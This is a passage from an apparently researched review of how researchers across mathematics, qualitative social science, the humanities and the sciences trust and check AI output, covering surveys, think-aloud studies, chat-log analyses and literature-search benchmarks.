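Checking can also take more work than the existence of Lean suggests, because chatbots often write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a proof checker can't verify until someone translates it into formal language. One respondent's project had stalled for weeks because an AI-generated paper on a closely related topic was so unclear that they couldn't work out what its main theorem meant. None of the paper's human authors could explain it. Another respondent felt insulted when professors gave them AI proofs to check. In both cases, the work of checking fell on someone other than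 the person who had used the AI.

### Qualitative research

In reflexive thematic analysis, a researcher reads interviews or other texts, attaches short labels called codes to passages, and develops themes from them. The method treats the researcher's background as a resource, so a nurse and a sociologist may find different themes in the same interviews without either being wrong.

In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries oppose using AI for this kind of work. Its authors include Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who created thematic analysis. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) summarises the signatories' reasons. They argue that AI generates text from statistical patterns and so cannot make meaning or reflect on its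 own position, that qualitative research is a human practice for understanding people, and that AI companies damage the environment and exploit workers in the Global South. The signatories describe the last reason as more ethical than methodological, but connected to the others (quoted in Glessmer, 2026).

The objection to harm would stand even if AI never made a mistake. The claim that AI cannot make meaning is harder to classify. It could be a prediction that AI will produce shallow analyses, which experts could test by comparing human and AI analyses without knowing which was which. But Jowsey and colleagues argue that the method requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". On that view, an AI analysis would not be reflexive, however insightful it seemed.

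Whether AI can be wrong at all depends on the type of qualitative research. Karhu and colleagues use an established distinction between "small-q" and "Big Q" work. Small-q researchers aim for objectivity. They often have two people code the same text separately, and if the two largely agree, they take this as evidence that the coding is reliable. An AI can be one of the coders, and poor agreement helps expose its mistakes. Big Q researchers, including those who use reflexive thematic analysis, don't expect two people to produce the same codes, so agreement isn't a measure of quality.

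In *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, Goh (2026) argues that the letter contradicts what researchers find in practice. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, cites a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, in which AI agreed with expert analysts 96% of the time, and an analysis of 298 reports for United Nations agencies, in which agreement was 92%.

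High agreement is good evidence for small-q work, but it doesn't answer people who reject agreement as a standard. Even in small-q work, the raw percentage can be misleadingly high. If a human and an AI each put 90% of passages in the same one of two categories, they would agree on 82% of passages by chance alone. The tasks may also be unusually easy. According to *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering* (2026), most successes so far involve applying codes to isolated statements, often from a list researchers drew up beforehand.

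Goh's argument is stronger where AI and humans disagreed. In the study of schoolchildren, the AI counted a child's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument, although the human analysts had dismissed it. The analysts then had to reconsider what they meant by reasoning. AI doesn't need to be reliable to be useful in this way, because even a bad suggestion can make a researcher reread a passage.

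Other critics of the letter accept more of its premises. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares its concerns about meaning-making, bias and environmental harm but thinks they don't justify rejecting every use. She wants to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, argue that generative AI isn't a single method and that scholars can configure many models, some of them open, for their own purposes. For example, a researcher might interpret some interviews alone and only then ask a model for competing interpretations. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting generative AI entirely could prevent qualitative methods from developing.

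Researchers mainly disagree about whether a person can use AI and still do the interpreting. Greenhalgh's distinction relies on the assumption that they can. Karhu and colleagues doubt that reading AI output teaches a researcher as much as working directly with the data, and add that many researchers enjoy building themes themselves. An experiment testing how well researchers understand their interviews after working with and without AI could help settle part of this disagreement, but not whether qualitative research ought to be a human practice.

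Some qualitative researchers object mainly to unreliable tools. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reject AI for qualitative coding because it tends to produce incorrect output, lacks meaningful documentation and comes from secretive companies. A well-documented open model with a low error rate would address much of their objection.

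Others combine both kinds of objection. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, did not use AI for its own thematic analysis. It cited evidence that AI misses underlying meanings and produces themes without clear boundaries, and Braun and Clarke's view that AI is incapable of the meaning-making the method requires. A better model could remove the first objection without changing the researchers' decision.

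### The humanities

Historians have more to say about errors. In *Generative AI and the Work of History*, Heppler (2025) describes trying to build a retrieval-based system on transcribed historical sources. The system sometimes did well early in a conversation, but it handled broader context poorly and lost track of the discussion over time. He also argues that hallucinations are mathematically inherent to language models, and asks why he should trust them when historians' work must be trustworthy and accurately cited.

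His experience with the system is stronger evidence than the mathematical argument. Even if hallucinations can never disappear, a historian needs to know how often they occur and how long they take to catch. Historians use archivists' catalogues even though those contain mistakes too. The error rate has also been changing. Blevins (2025) reports in *Generative AI and History in 2025* that models that reason through intermediate steps hallucinate less and opened up new uses for historians that year.

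Historians also worry that a model can give different answers to the same question. *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, from the history institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IH PAN), treats this as a significant problem. It clearly is one for factual questions, such as when a treaty was signed, but two explanations of why the treaty failed may both be defensible, so variation there is weak evidence of unreliability. The article nevertheless predicts that historians will keep using AI, with more realistic expectations.

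Other objections concern what historical work is. A report hosted by the Simpson Center (2026), a humanities centre at the University of Washington, says that "AI does not do what historians do". But it also says historians can't opt out of AI, and it recommends caution, guardrails and an obligation to acknowledge any use.

Scholars in the digital humanities, who study culture and history with computational methods, are similarly divided. *A dancing bear, a colleague, or a sharpened toolbox?* (2026) draws on 76 survey responses and 15 interviews. Many participants thought AI made them more efficient and helped them learn new skills, while others worried about its effects on scholarly identity and intellectual labour. Information Matters' *Expert colleague or dancing bear* (2026) reports that scholars used AI to write code and clean up text from old scans. The dancing bear in both titles is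 a sceptic's image for a tool that is impressive to watch but not always competent. This doubt about reliability is separate from the worry about scholarly identity.

Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025), in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, asked 99 digital humanists which uses of AI most needed disclosure. Respondents in every discipline put writing and rewriting first, except computer scientists, who put brainstorming first. This suggests that most of these scholars see writing as an important part of their contribution. It doesn't show how much they trust AI to write, because people can want disclosure even of a tool they consider excellent.

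Interest in AI also varies greatly within the humanities. According to the University of Luxembourg's *Artificial intelligence and history*, more than 90% of 60 people surveyed at the university's centre for digital history used AI. People at such a centre have chosen to work with new technology, so they don't represent historians in general, but the figure shows that studying history doesn't in itself make people avoid AI.

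### How well the explanations fit

A Danish survey helps compare the explanations because it covered specific uses of AI. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in the research process*, Andersen, Degn and colleagues (2025) collected 2,534 responses from researchers in Denmark in early 2024 on 32 uses of AI, including how each affected research integrity. DFIR's *GenAI*, a summary by Denmark's council for research and innovation policy, sorts the researchers into three groups. The most sceptical 24% accepted AI only as a language assistant for drafting text. Another 35% also accepted it for analysis and finding patterns, but not for developing ideas or reviewing papers. The remaining 41% were positive about most uses.

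The most sceptical group contained a disproportionate number of researchers from the humanities, qualitative social science and theoretical natural science. The difficulty of checking AI output doesn't explain this combination well, because a theoretical physicist can check an AI's derivation line by line, while a literary scholar has no comparable procedure for an interpretation. In all these fields, the researcher's reasoning makes up most of the result, and no separate experiment supports it.

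Yet even the most sceptical group accepted AI for drafting text. If they regarded every part of writing as research, they should have rejected this use first. They seem to be protecting the reasoning more than the wording. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' finding on disclosure, since a scholar may accept help with the wording and still want readers to know about it.

Evidence from sociology also suggests that being able to check AI output has a limited effect on trust. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) reports that sociologists who used computational methods differed surprisingly little from their colleagues in their use of AI and attitudes to it. Trust in AI output was low regardless of respondents' expertise or how often they used AI. If technical skill increased trust by making output easier to check, the computational sociologists should have trusted AI more than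 their colleagues did. The test is imperfect, because sociologists used AI mainly for help with writing, and knowing how to program doesn't make a paragraph easier to check.

How hard AI output is to check explains which tasks researchers within a discipline give to AI better than it explains differences between disciplines. Digital humanists who use AI to write code can see whether the program runs, and they can compare cleaned-up text with the original scan. Neither check works for an interpretation of a poem. A survey that reports one level of acceptance for "the humanities" averages over these different tasks.

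Differing norms on credit and training best fit the results of the mathematicians' survey. AI was already solving important problems, and mathematicians had better ways to check its work than most researchers, but many respondents still feared for their education and careers. This evidence is biased, however, because graduate students and postdocs are still training and looking for permanent jobs, so they have more reason than tenured professors to worry about both. Some respondents wanted clear rules more than a ban. One said they would strictly follow a field-wide agreement on AI use, but without one they felt pressure to use AI to keep up.

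In the survey by Trivedi and colleagues, 70% of medical researchers said they always disclosed their use of AI, compared with 34% in STEM. Medical researchers may think AI is less reliable, or they may be used to stricter reporting rules, but we can't tell which from their disclosure rate.

None of these surveys included a question about whether researchers would still refuse a tool that made no mistakes, so it is unclear how much acceptance would rise if AI became more accurate. If, for example, 20% of the researchers in a field refused to use AI and three-quarters of them objected on principle, at most 5% of the field would start using it once it was perfect. Some current users might also stop, because they fear that a perfect tool would leave them nothing to discover.

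## How researchers check AI output in practice

Researchers mostly check AI output alone, using quick methods such as comparing it with what they already know, looking up a reference or running the code. They seldom ask a colleague to review it or write a formal test. These habits work less well for people who know little about the subject, who are often the people most attracted to AI.

The publishers' surveys give little detail about how researchers check AI output. In OUP's survey, 80% of respondents said they always cross-check it, but some may have meant that they reread it and others that they open every cited paper. Better evidence comes from studies that observed researchers at work or asked them to describe a particular task, and from AI companies' analyses of their own users' chats.

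### Watching researchers use literature tools

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers to think aloud while they used AI to explore a body of literature. The participants worked in fields from astrophysics to industrial labour history. Most were doctoral students, and many of them had learned to do research before AI tools became common. The Zoom sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes each.

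Participants started with a paper close to their own field and explored it with an AI tool of their choice. They then used Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citations and similar content, to identify two to four research directions and outline a literature review. Next, they pursued one direction in Elicit, where they searched for more papers, brainstormed research questions, and judged the summaries and outlines it wrote. Finally, they discussed how such tools might fit into their own projects.

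Participants based many of their judgements on what they already knew. One assessed some plots by comparing the number of data points and the error bars with those in earlier projects. Another dismissed a summary as "pretty basic" because it contained almost nothing new. This kind of comparison works well when the tool repeats something the reader knows, which is when the tool is least useful, but it helps much less when the tool produces something new.

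Participants also trusted a paper more if they recognised its author. When they didn't, they looked at its methods, citation count, relevance and where it was published. These are sensible ways to judge a paper, but they don't test what the AI wrote about it. An AI summary can get the main result wrong even if an excellent epidemiologist wrote the paper. Recognising the author also does little to guard against fabricated references, which often name real authors.

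Eight of the 15 participants rechecked citations by hand. They looked up names, years and references, sometimes more than once. One preferred to read the abstract first because a tool had previously taken things out of context. That is a better check than a title search, which would not catch the real but unrelated references that another participant had received. Gautam and colleagues write in their discussion that participants consistently verified every AI output. That claim seems too strong when only eight rechecked citations by hand, though the other seven may have checked in other ways.

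Some participants checked the output by asking the tool about it. One asked for references and for the reasoning behind its claims, then compared the claims with established facts. References give the researcher something to look up, but an explanation of the reasoning is less useful on its own because it comes from the same model and may be wrong in the same way. When another participant told ChatGPT that a reference didn't exist, it apologised and offered more references, but this didn't restore the participant's trust.

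Ten participants kept AI to work they considered low-stakes, such as getting an overview of a topic, and did the deeper analysis themselves. One of the examples Gautam and colleagues give is a participant who had used ChatGPT and Perplexity for tasks that included "finding a research gap". But whether a task is low-stakes depends on what the researcher does with the answer. If the tool misses a paper that already filled the gap, a doctoral student may spend a year repeating that work.

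Seven participants complained that the tools sounded confident whether or not a clear answer existed. In *What Are Best Practices for AI Use in Early-Stage Scientific Research?*, an article from the University of Texas iSchool, Gautam says that researchers became more suspicious the more confident a tool sounded. This suspicion lowers their average trust and may protect them from overtrust, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, because a tool that sounds confident about nearly everything sounds the same when it is wrong.

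### Checking in an unfamiliar field

Gautam and colleagues found that participants tended to rely on AI to get started in research areas they didn't know. Most of their checks would work badly in these areas, because a newcomer doesn't recognise the leading authors and has no earlier results for comparison. Some participants wrote long, detailed prompts to get more specific answers, but a newcomer may not know which details to include.

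A newcomer to a field can check a claim by reading the cited passage, but finding omissions is much harder. Suppose an expert can name 20 important papers on a topic and a tool finds 14 of them. The expert can then estimate the tool's recall at 70%. Formal tests of literature tools work in roughly the same way on a larger scale. The true figure is probably lower, because the papers an expert remembers are likely to be well known and easy to find. A newcomer has no such list but could use the references in a recent review article instead.

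Some participants judged the tools on unfamiliar topics by how they performed on familiar ones. UT iSchool reports that experts doubted the tools' answers to questions outside their expertise because they had seen the tools recommend oddly irrelevant papers in their own fields. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can lead to too much or too little trust if the tool covers the two fields unequally, which might happen if one field publishes mostly in open journals and the other mostly in books.

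The study provides only indirect evidence about unfamiliar fields, because the participants worked close to their own. Their methods for checking AI output require knowledge that researchers may lack in an unfamiliar field, a problem participants also raised. One associate professor worried that students would not be able to tell whether information from an AI tool applied to their question.

No one graded the tools' output, so the sessions can't show whether the answers participants distrusted were wrong. Gautam told UT iSchool that thinking aloud reduces the effect of being observed, but the paper warns that putting a judgement into words may change it. The paper's view seems more likely to be right, since people who have to explain every decision on a recorded call will probably check more than they would alone.

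### What researchers say in interviews

Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen (2026), in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence*, interviewed 13 people in Switzerland, including scientists, animal welfare officers and regulators, who use the results of animal experiments in their work. Making sense of this evidence is difficult even without AI, since more than 90% of drugs that enter clinical development fail and some of the relevant evidence is unpublished.

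These participants valued AI most for finding papers, screening them and extracting details. They were more cautious about letting it interpret the evidence or judge the quality of a study. A scientist can check an extracted number of mice against the methods section in a minute. There is no equivalent check for a quality judgement, partly because the participants didn't share a standard for quality. Regulators looked for independent replication and compliance with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of formal rules for safety studies. One professor refused to read papers that relied on tests the professor considered irrelevant to the human illness. A single AI quality score for each paper might not suit both the regulators and the professor.

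One participant gave up using AI to find literature. A teaching associate in the think-aloud study had also abandoned AI tools after they repeatedly gave confident answers that had little to do with the question. Both may have been right about the tools they tried. But Lee and See's model predicts that people who stop using a tool also stop learning how well it works, so a justified decision can turn into undertrust when the tool improves.

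Silverchair, a company that supplies technology to academic publishers, interviewed researchers in one scientific field, from doctoral students to senior professors. Most of them brought up fabricated references before the interviewers did. An AI tool had told one researcher about a nonexistent 2020 paper by his own supervisor. He was unusually well placed to catch the error, but the reference would have looked plausible to almost anyone else.

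Another interviewee said that the usual remedy, searching for a suspicious reference, can fail because the search engine's AI summary may confirm that an invented paper exists. Published papers that cite an invented work can also give it an entry in Google Scholar. A search result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and a careful researcher has to open the paper itself.

These stories are useful examples but weak evidence of how common the problem is. Silverchair doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and it was also testing their interest in possible AI products. It concludes that researchers need tools built on licensed full text, which publishers are in a good position to sell. Two interviewees guessed that general chatbots fail on specific questions because they learned from abstracts, and Silverchair's article treats this as fact.

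All but one of the interviewees had formed their views from free tools, standard institutional licences or general chat applications. Wiley also found that few researchers had tried specialised tools, which makes this more plausible. The interviewees' distrust may be justified for the tools they know but excessive for others.

### Checking code that AI wrote

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) provides the most detailed figures on checking. It analyses 527 written accounts from a survey of researchers who program, conducted in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one occasion when they used AI for research programming and explained how they decided that the output was acceptable. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and about 62% mainly used ChatGPT.

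To quantify the accounts, one researcher read a random 106 of them and drafted a list of categories. All three researchers then categorised two batches of 25 accounts independently, and refined the list after comparing their results. Their agreement reached 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is reasonable, though it suggests that a fair number of accounts were ambiguous. One researcher categorised the rest alone, and the group discussed 16 difficult cases.

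The researchers counted only what a respondent explicitly mentioned. Someone who wrote about looking at a graph counted as having inspected it, but not as having run the code, even though the code had to run to produce the graph. "I tested it" counted as running the code unless the respondent mentioned something like unit tests, small programs that automatically check whether other code gives the expected results. The researchers set aside 21 accounts that were too vague to categorise and calculated percentages from the remaining 506.

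| Reported check | Accounts | Share of 506 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the code | 267 | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 114 | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 98 | 19.4% |
| Inspected a graph or other visual output | 82 | 16.2% |
| Used intuition or knowledge of the field | 56 | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 45 | 8.9% |
| Compared with a known result | 38 | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 14 | 2.8% |
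| Used unit tests or another test suite | 14 | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 10 | 2.0% |
| Checked the mathematics by hand | 6 | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI tool | 2 | 0.4% |

Running the code is a good check for some tasks and nearly worthless for others. If a researcher asks ChatGPT to fix an error message, running the code shows whether the message is gone, but not whether the fix broke something else. It shows very little about a script that merges two tables, because the script can drop participants with missing values and still run without an error. One respondent addressed this by making two small files of mock data for which the right answer was obvious. That check would expose the fault if one of the mock participants had a missing value.

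Respondents seem to have adjusted their checks somewhat to the task. Running the code was the only reported check in 35% of accounts of debugging (31 of 88) and 21% of accounts of handling data (26 of 121), but in only 12% of accounts of mathematical computing and 13% of accounts of statistical analysis. In the last two areas, about half or more of the respondents described several checks. Some compared results with published examples, and one used a small dataset whose regression result they already knew.

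People who used AI to make graphs mostly checked them just by looking, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Looking is enough to check a change of colour, but not to check code that also filters the data before drawing the graph, because a graph of the wrong participants can look just as good.

O'Brien and colleagues think it matters more whether a check brings in outside evidence than whether it is formal. A researcher who runs the code or asks the same AI to explain it gets no evidence from outside the exchange with the tool. A published result, a hand calculation or a colleague can reveal an error that both the researcher and the AI missed. The numbers of accounts that mention a reference, a known result, a colleague or a hand calculation add up to 99. Some accounts may be counted more than once, so at most a fifth of respondents reported this kind of outside evidence.

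Tests and reviews are rare partly because scientific programmers have long tended not to use them. But 29% of the same respondents said they regularly used unit tests and 34% said the same of code review, so one would expect more than 3% to mention tests and more than 2% to mention reviews. Perhaps they use these methods for larger pieces of software but not for a few lines from ChatGPT. Some may also have used them without mentioning it. The figures are best read as minimums, though a few people may have overstated how carefully they check.

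One respondent said they read the code less as it became longer and more complicated, and relied more on running it to see what happened. Many researchers probably do the same because longer code takes more time to read, but it also has more places where an error can go unnoticed.

AI can also help with checking. One respondent who was reviewing a paper could tell from its results that something was wrong, but the code was about 2,000 lines long. ChatGPT found the error at once. This was a fairly safe use of AI because the reviewer already knew what kind of mistake to expect and could confirm it by reading the relevant lines.

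### Confidence without more checking

Respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in three things: doing the task without AI, the tool's ability to do it, and their own ability to evaluate the output. The number of checks people reported was almost unrelated to their confidence in evaluating the output, with a correlation of 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their confidence also didn't depend reliably on which of the five most common checks they reported.

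Respondents' confidence in their evaluation correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task alone (0.30). These two ratings were almost unrelated to each other, so together they account for about a fifth of the variance in evaluation confidence, while the number of checks accounts for less than 1%. With 459 respondents, the true correlation for the number of checks could plausibly be as high as about 0.14, which is still less than half of either of the other two correlations.

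O'Brien and colleagues say that trust may be replacing checking. They cite an earlier survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in AI evaluated its output less critically. They also note that brief accounts are a crude measure of checking, since someone who says "I ran it" may have carefully compared the output with expected values. Alternatively, confidence may depend more on what checks reveal than on how many there are. A user whose code works the first time has some reason to think better of both the tool and their own judgement.

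Researchers' confidence in themselves may also be justified. An experienced statistician may learn more from one look at a table of results than a beginner learns from four separate checks. Respondents with less than about four years of programming experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more experience tended to rate themselves above the tool. Yet both groups reported similar checks, so beginners were using AI for work they were less sure they could do themselves and judging it by much the same methods as people who could have written the code. A judgment that the output looks right is less reliable when it comes from someone who doesn't know what correct output looks like.

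One result suggests that respondents were less confident when output was harder to check. Their confidence averaged 4.32 out of 5 when evaluating graphs and 3.86 when evaluating fixes for errors. This makes sense because the side effects of a fix, unlike the result of a formatting request, often aren't visible.

These findings don't establish overtrust, because nobody examined the code to see whether it was correct. O'Brien and colleagues say their results don't show that people check too much or too little. The response rate is unknown because they recruited through mailing lists and online communities for scientific programming, and people shared the link. Respondents also chose which occasion to describe. Someone who thought an AI tool was bad at statistics would have had no statistical task to report, which could make confidence in the tools look higher and more uniform than it is.

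The data also come from a time when most respondents weren't using coding agents. An agent runs its own code and repairs the errors before the researcher sees the result, so researchers now learn very little from the most common check in the table. A program that runs without errors can even increase trust when it shouldn't, because it feels like confirmation but doesn't show that the results are correct. O'Brien and colleagues expect researchers to put more effort into judging whether an agent's own tests are suitable. For the merge script, a researcher would check whether any of the agent's test data had missing values.

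### Records of scientists' chats

OpenAI could study behaviour on a much larger scale without relying on anyone's memory. Liao and colleagues analysed more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication another 27%, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

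Liao and colleagues report that scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. They present this rate as evidence that scientists remain involved in carrying out their research. About two-thirds of requests led to no follow-up, and the rate does not measure how often scientists verified an answer.

One reason is that a follow-up needn't involve verification. A scientist can ask ChatGPT to shorten a paragraph without checking whether it's true. Another is that most verification doesn't appear in the chat. Of the 12 checks in the table above, only asking the AI to explain its code has to happen in the chat, and fewer than 3% of respondents mentioned it. A scientist who copies code from ChatGPT and runs it on a laptop, or reads a cited paper in the library, appears in the records as someone who didn't follow up. Codex records may capture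 more of these checks, since the agent can run code itself.

Checks that find a problem are also more likely to appear in the chat than checks that don't. A scientist might verify every answer outside the chat and return only to complain about errors. If 30% of the answers are wrong, the follow-up rate is 30%. If a better model then gets only 10% wrong, the rate falls to 10%, even though the scientist still checks every answer. A falling follow-up rate could therefore mean that researchers have become less careful or that the answers have improved.

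Within the same type of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed greater scientific expertise. Scientists with calibrated trust would do this if the tools were less reliable on such requests. The same pattern would also appear if expert questions gave people more to discuss, or if scientists did all their checking elsewhere and came back more often because more of the answers were wrong. The investigators would have needed to know which answers were correct to choose between these explanations.

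Liao and colleagues compare AI use across three age groups and seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials science, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics, and physics. Fields use AI for different work, so a higher overall follow-up rate doesn't necessarily mean that scientists in that field are more careful. If scientists in every field followed up on 40% of coding requests and 20% of reading requests, a field with three-quarters coding requests and one-quarter reading requests would have an overall rate of 35%, while a field with the opposite mix would have a rate of 25%. The comparison doesn't cover the humanities or social sciences, so it can't help explain why researchers in those fields are often more reluctant to use AI.

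OpenAI used automated tools to classify the messages, and its team saw only the categories. This protected the scientists' privacy, but 许 (2026) notes in the China Science Daily article *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* that it also prevented people from verifying the labels. Modest errors wouldn't change the overall picture much. If the software mislabelled one request in ten in each direction, a measured follow-up rate of 33% would correspond to a true rate of about 29%. Errors would matter more for the comparison by expertise if the software made them more often on technical requests.

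The choice of users is a bigger limitation. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains that researchers applied for free access to the company's most advanced models, and that OpenAI would fill the first 10,000 places by lottery. A lottery prevents a company from picking the applicants most likely to make its product look good, but everyone who entered already wanted ChatGPT. The teaching associate who gave up on AI tools would probably not have applied. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that scientists use its product heavily and responsibly, and outsiders can't easily repeat an analysis of private chats.

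In a less flattering result from the company, about 45% of the 251 scientists who answered a survey said that the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited ChatGPT's value. The same respondents estimated that AI let them complete research tasks almost twice as fast. Both can be true if checking uses up only part of the time saved, but Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people are often bad at judging their own productivity. The 45% figure suggests that scientists do a good deal of checking, much of which may happen outside the chat.

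Other AI companies have analysed their users' records too. Codreanu and colleagues used about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, but had to use software to identify the scientific ones, whereas OpenAI knew that its users were enrolled researchers. The Google team relied on a survey to learn how much time scientists spent on verification, and respondents said it was substantial. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Larger samples make such results more precise, but they don't show checks made outside the chat.

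### The same check seen in three ways

The same check can look different depending on the source of evidence. A biologist might ask ChatGPT for a script to merge two tables, try it on a ten-row file, compare the result with one she worked out by hand, and then use the script on her real data. An observer would see the whole check and could learn why she chose those ten rows. If she answered a survey about it a month later, she might write only that she ran the code and it worked. OpenAI's records would contain her request and no follow-up, so they would not show the check.

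Observation is the best of these methods for finding out what prompts a check. O'Brien and colleagues describe an earlier study of 22 professional analysts who first looked at the steps an AI had taken, then checked whether the data made sense if something seemed wrong. Few people would remember that sequence well enough to write it down. But observers can watch only small numbers of people, usually on tasks the investigators have set.

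Written accounts reach more people and cover real work, so they can show that reviews by colleagues are much rarer than running the code. They are less reliable for exact frequencies, because people leave out steps they think are too obvious to mention. Chat records include these steps if they happen inside the chat, along with things that people may not want to admit. According to 许, more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's data used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this in peer review.

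A stronger study would record a researcher's whole screen, with consent, and later have experts grade the AI output. It could then measure *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, which helps determine whether the check is worth doing. For example, if AI-written scripts contained 50 errors and running them exposed 10, *d* would be 20%. None of these studies measured *d*, so they can show that running the code is the most common check but not how many errors it finds.

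## Tests of AI on literature search, summaries and writing

AI tools that search for papers before answering now rarely invent references, but they miss many relevant papers and often overstate papers' conclusions. These findings come from tests that compare a tool's output with a known answer, such as an expert's list of papers or the text of an abstract.

### Finding relevant papers

Measuring recall requires a list of everything a tool should have found. David Schultz of the University of Manchester had such a list for the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025, he and his colleagues had searched four databases for that exact phrase and collected 102 articles. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked five AI tools in July and August 2026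 to find the same articles without access to the review.

| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 (41%) | 82 (80%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 (39%) | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least 16 (16%) | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 (15%) | 79 (77%) |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 (7%) | Not tested |

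Without a login, the five tools together found only 57 of the articles. Gemini reported 35 but named only 16, so the true total may be a little higher. Codex and Claude Code are coding agents that run on the user's own computer and can use its browser, so the team could sign in to the university library and repeat these two agents' searches.

The login mattered more than the choice of tool. Codex found almost three times as many articles as Claude Code without it, but the two were nearly level once they had it. Most of the gain came from journals on Wiley's platform, where Claude Code went from 12 articles to 53. Much of the difference without the login came from which websites each tool could read, so those figures alone could mislead a reader into thinking that one company's model was much better at searching. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after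 a year, but its site blocked Claude Code's automated requests and allowed Codex's.

Some articles were hard to find even for a tool with access. Web of Science, which indexes titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183. The journal *Weather* puts its articles from before about 2005 online only as scanned images, so no search can match the phrase inside them. The tools found two of those 11 articles.

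These barriers reduce the number of articles a tool finds and bias the results toward recent ones. Without a login, the five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A newcomer who relied on them could easily think the topic was newer than it is. The login removed this bias for Codex but not for Claude Code, which still found only 39% of the articles from before 2000.

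Many of the articles the tools missed were minor, since 84 of the 102 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. But individual tools also found only 4 to 12 of the 18 articles in which it plays a substantial part. Recall on an ordinary topic could be lower, because an idea that authors describe in different words is harder to search for than an exact phrase. It could also be higher, because an article about the topic is easier to find than a passing mention deep in an article.

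*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) covered many more topics, all within research on language models. The researchers took 72 highly cited literature surveys written by experts, gave seven research agents the topic of each, and counted how many of the survey's papers the agents found. Recall ranged from 3% for ByteDance's Doubao to 21% for OpenAI's o3. In a later test of three newer agents, the best recall was only 25%, and the gain came mainly from listing more papers, which lowered precision.

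Part of the shortfall arises because the lists were too short. On average, o3 found 11 of the 53 papers that an expert had cited, and about 29% of the papers it listed were on the expert's list, so it listed roughly 38. Even if all 38 had been on the expert's list, o3 would have found only about 70% of the expert's papers. A researcher may therefore find more of the relevant papers by asking for a complete list than by asking for a report.

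Zhang and colleagues also gave agents no credit for finding the expert survey itself, because a survey is not on its own list of papers. Agents did so in 119 of 504 runs. A researcher would probably value the survey more than any other result, since its bibliography contains everything on the list.

An expert's list is also an imperfect standard. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a language model judged only 51% of the papers in human reference lists to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of those chosen by the best automated rankings. Experts do cite friends, rivals and whatever they happened to read. But they also cite software and statistical methods, which a judge looking for papers on the same topic would mark as irrelevant even though the citation is necessary. If only 51% of the papers in the expert surveys mattered, and every listed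 paper that the best newer agent found was one of them, the agent would still have found only 49% of the papers that mattered.

In *Inspire*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an unsolved research problem and asked for earlier work that could help. The agents found a single relevant paper more readily than a broad set. One paper may be all a chemist needs to start reading, but a systematic review aims to include every relevant study.

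### A benchmark with scores under 10%

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) review the evidence on research agents and mention a literature discovery benchmark on which models found under a tenth of the hard targets. They don't name the models but note that all were older than the ones they used for their own work, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

The *AutoResearchBench* benchmark (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The models searched more than three million papers to answer 1,000 computer science questions. For 600 of these, they had to identify one particular paper or recognise that no paper fitted the description. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 9.4% correct. For the other 400, they had to find every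 paper that met certain conditions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 9.3%.

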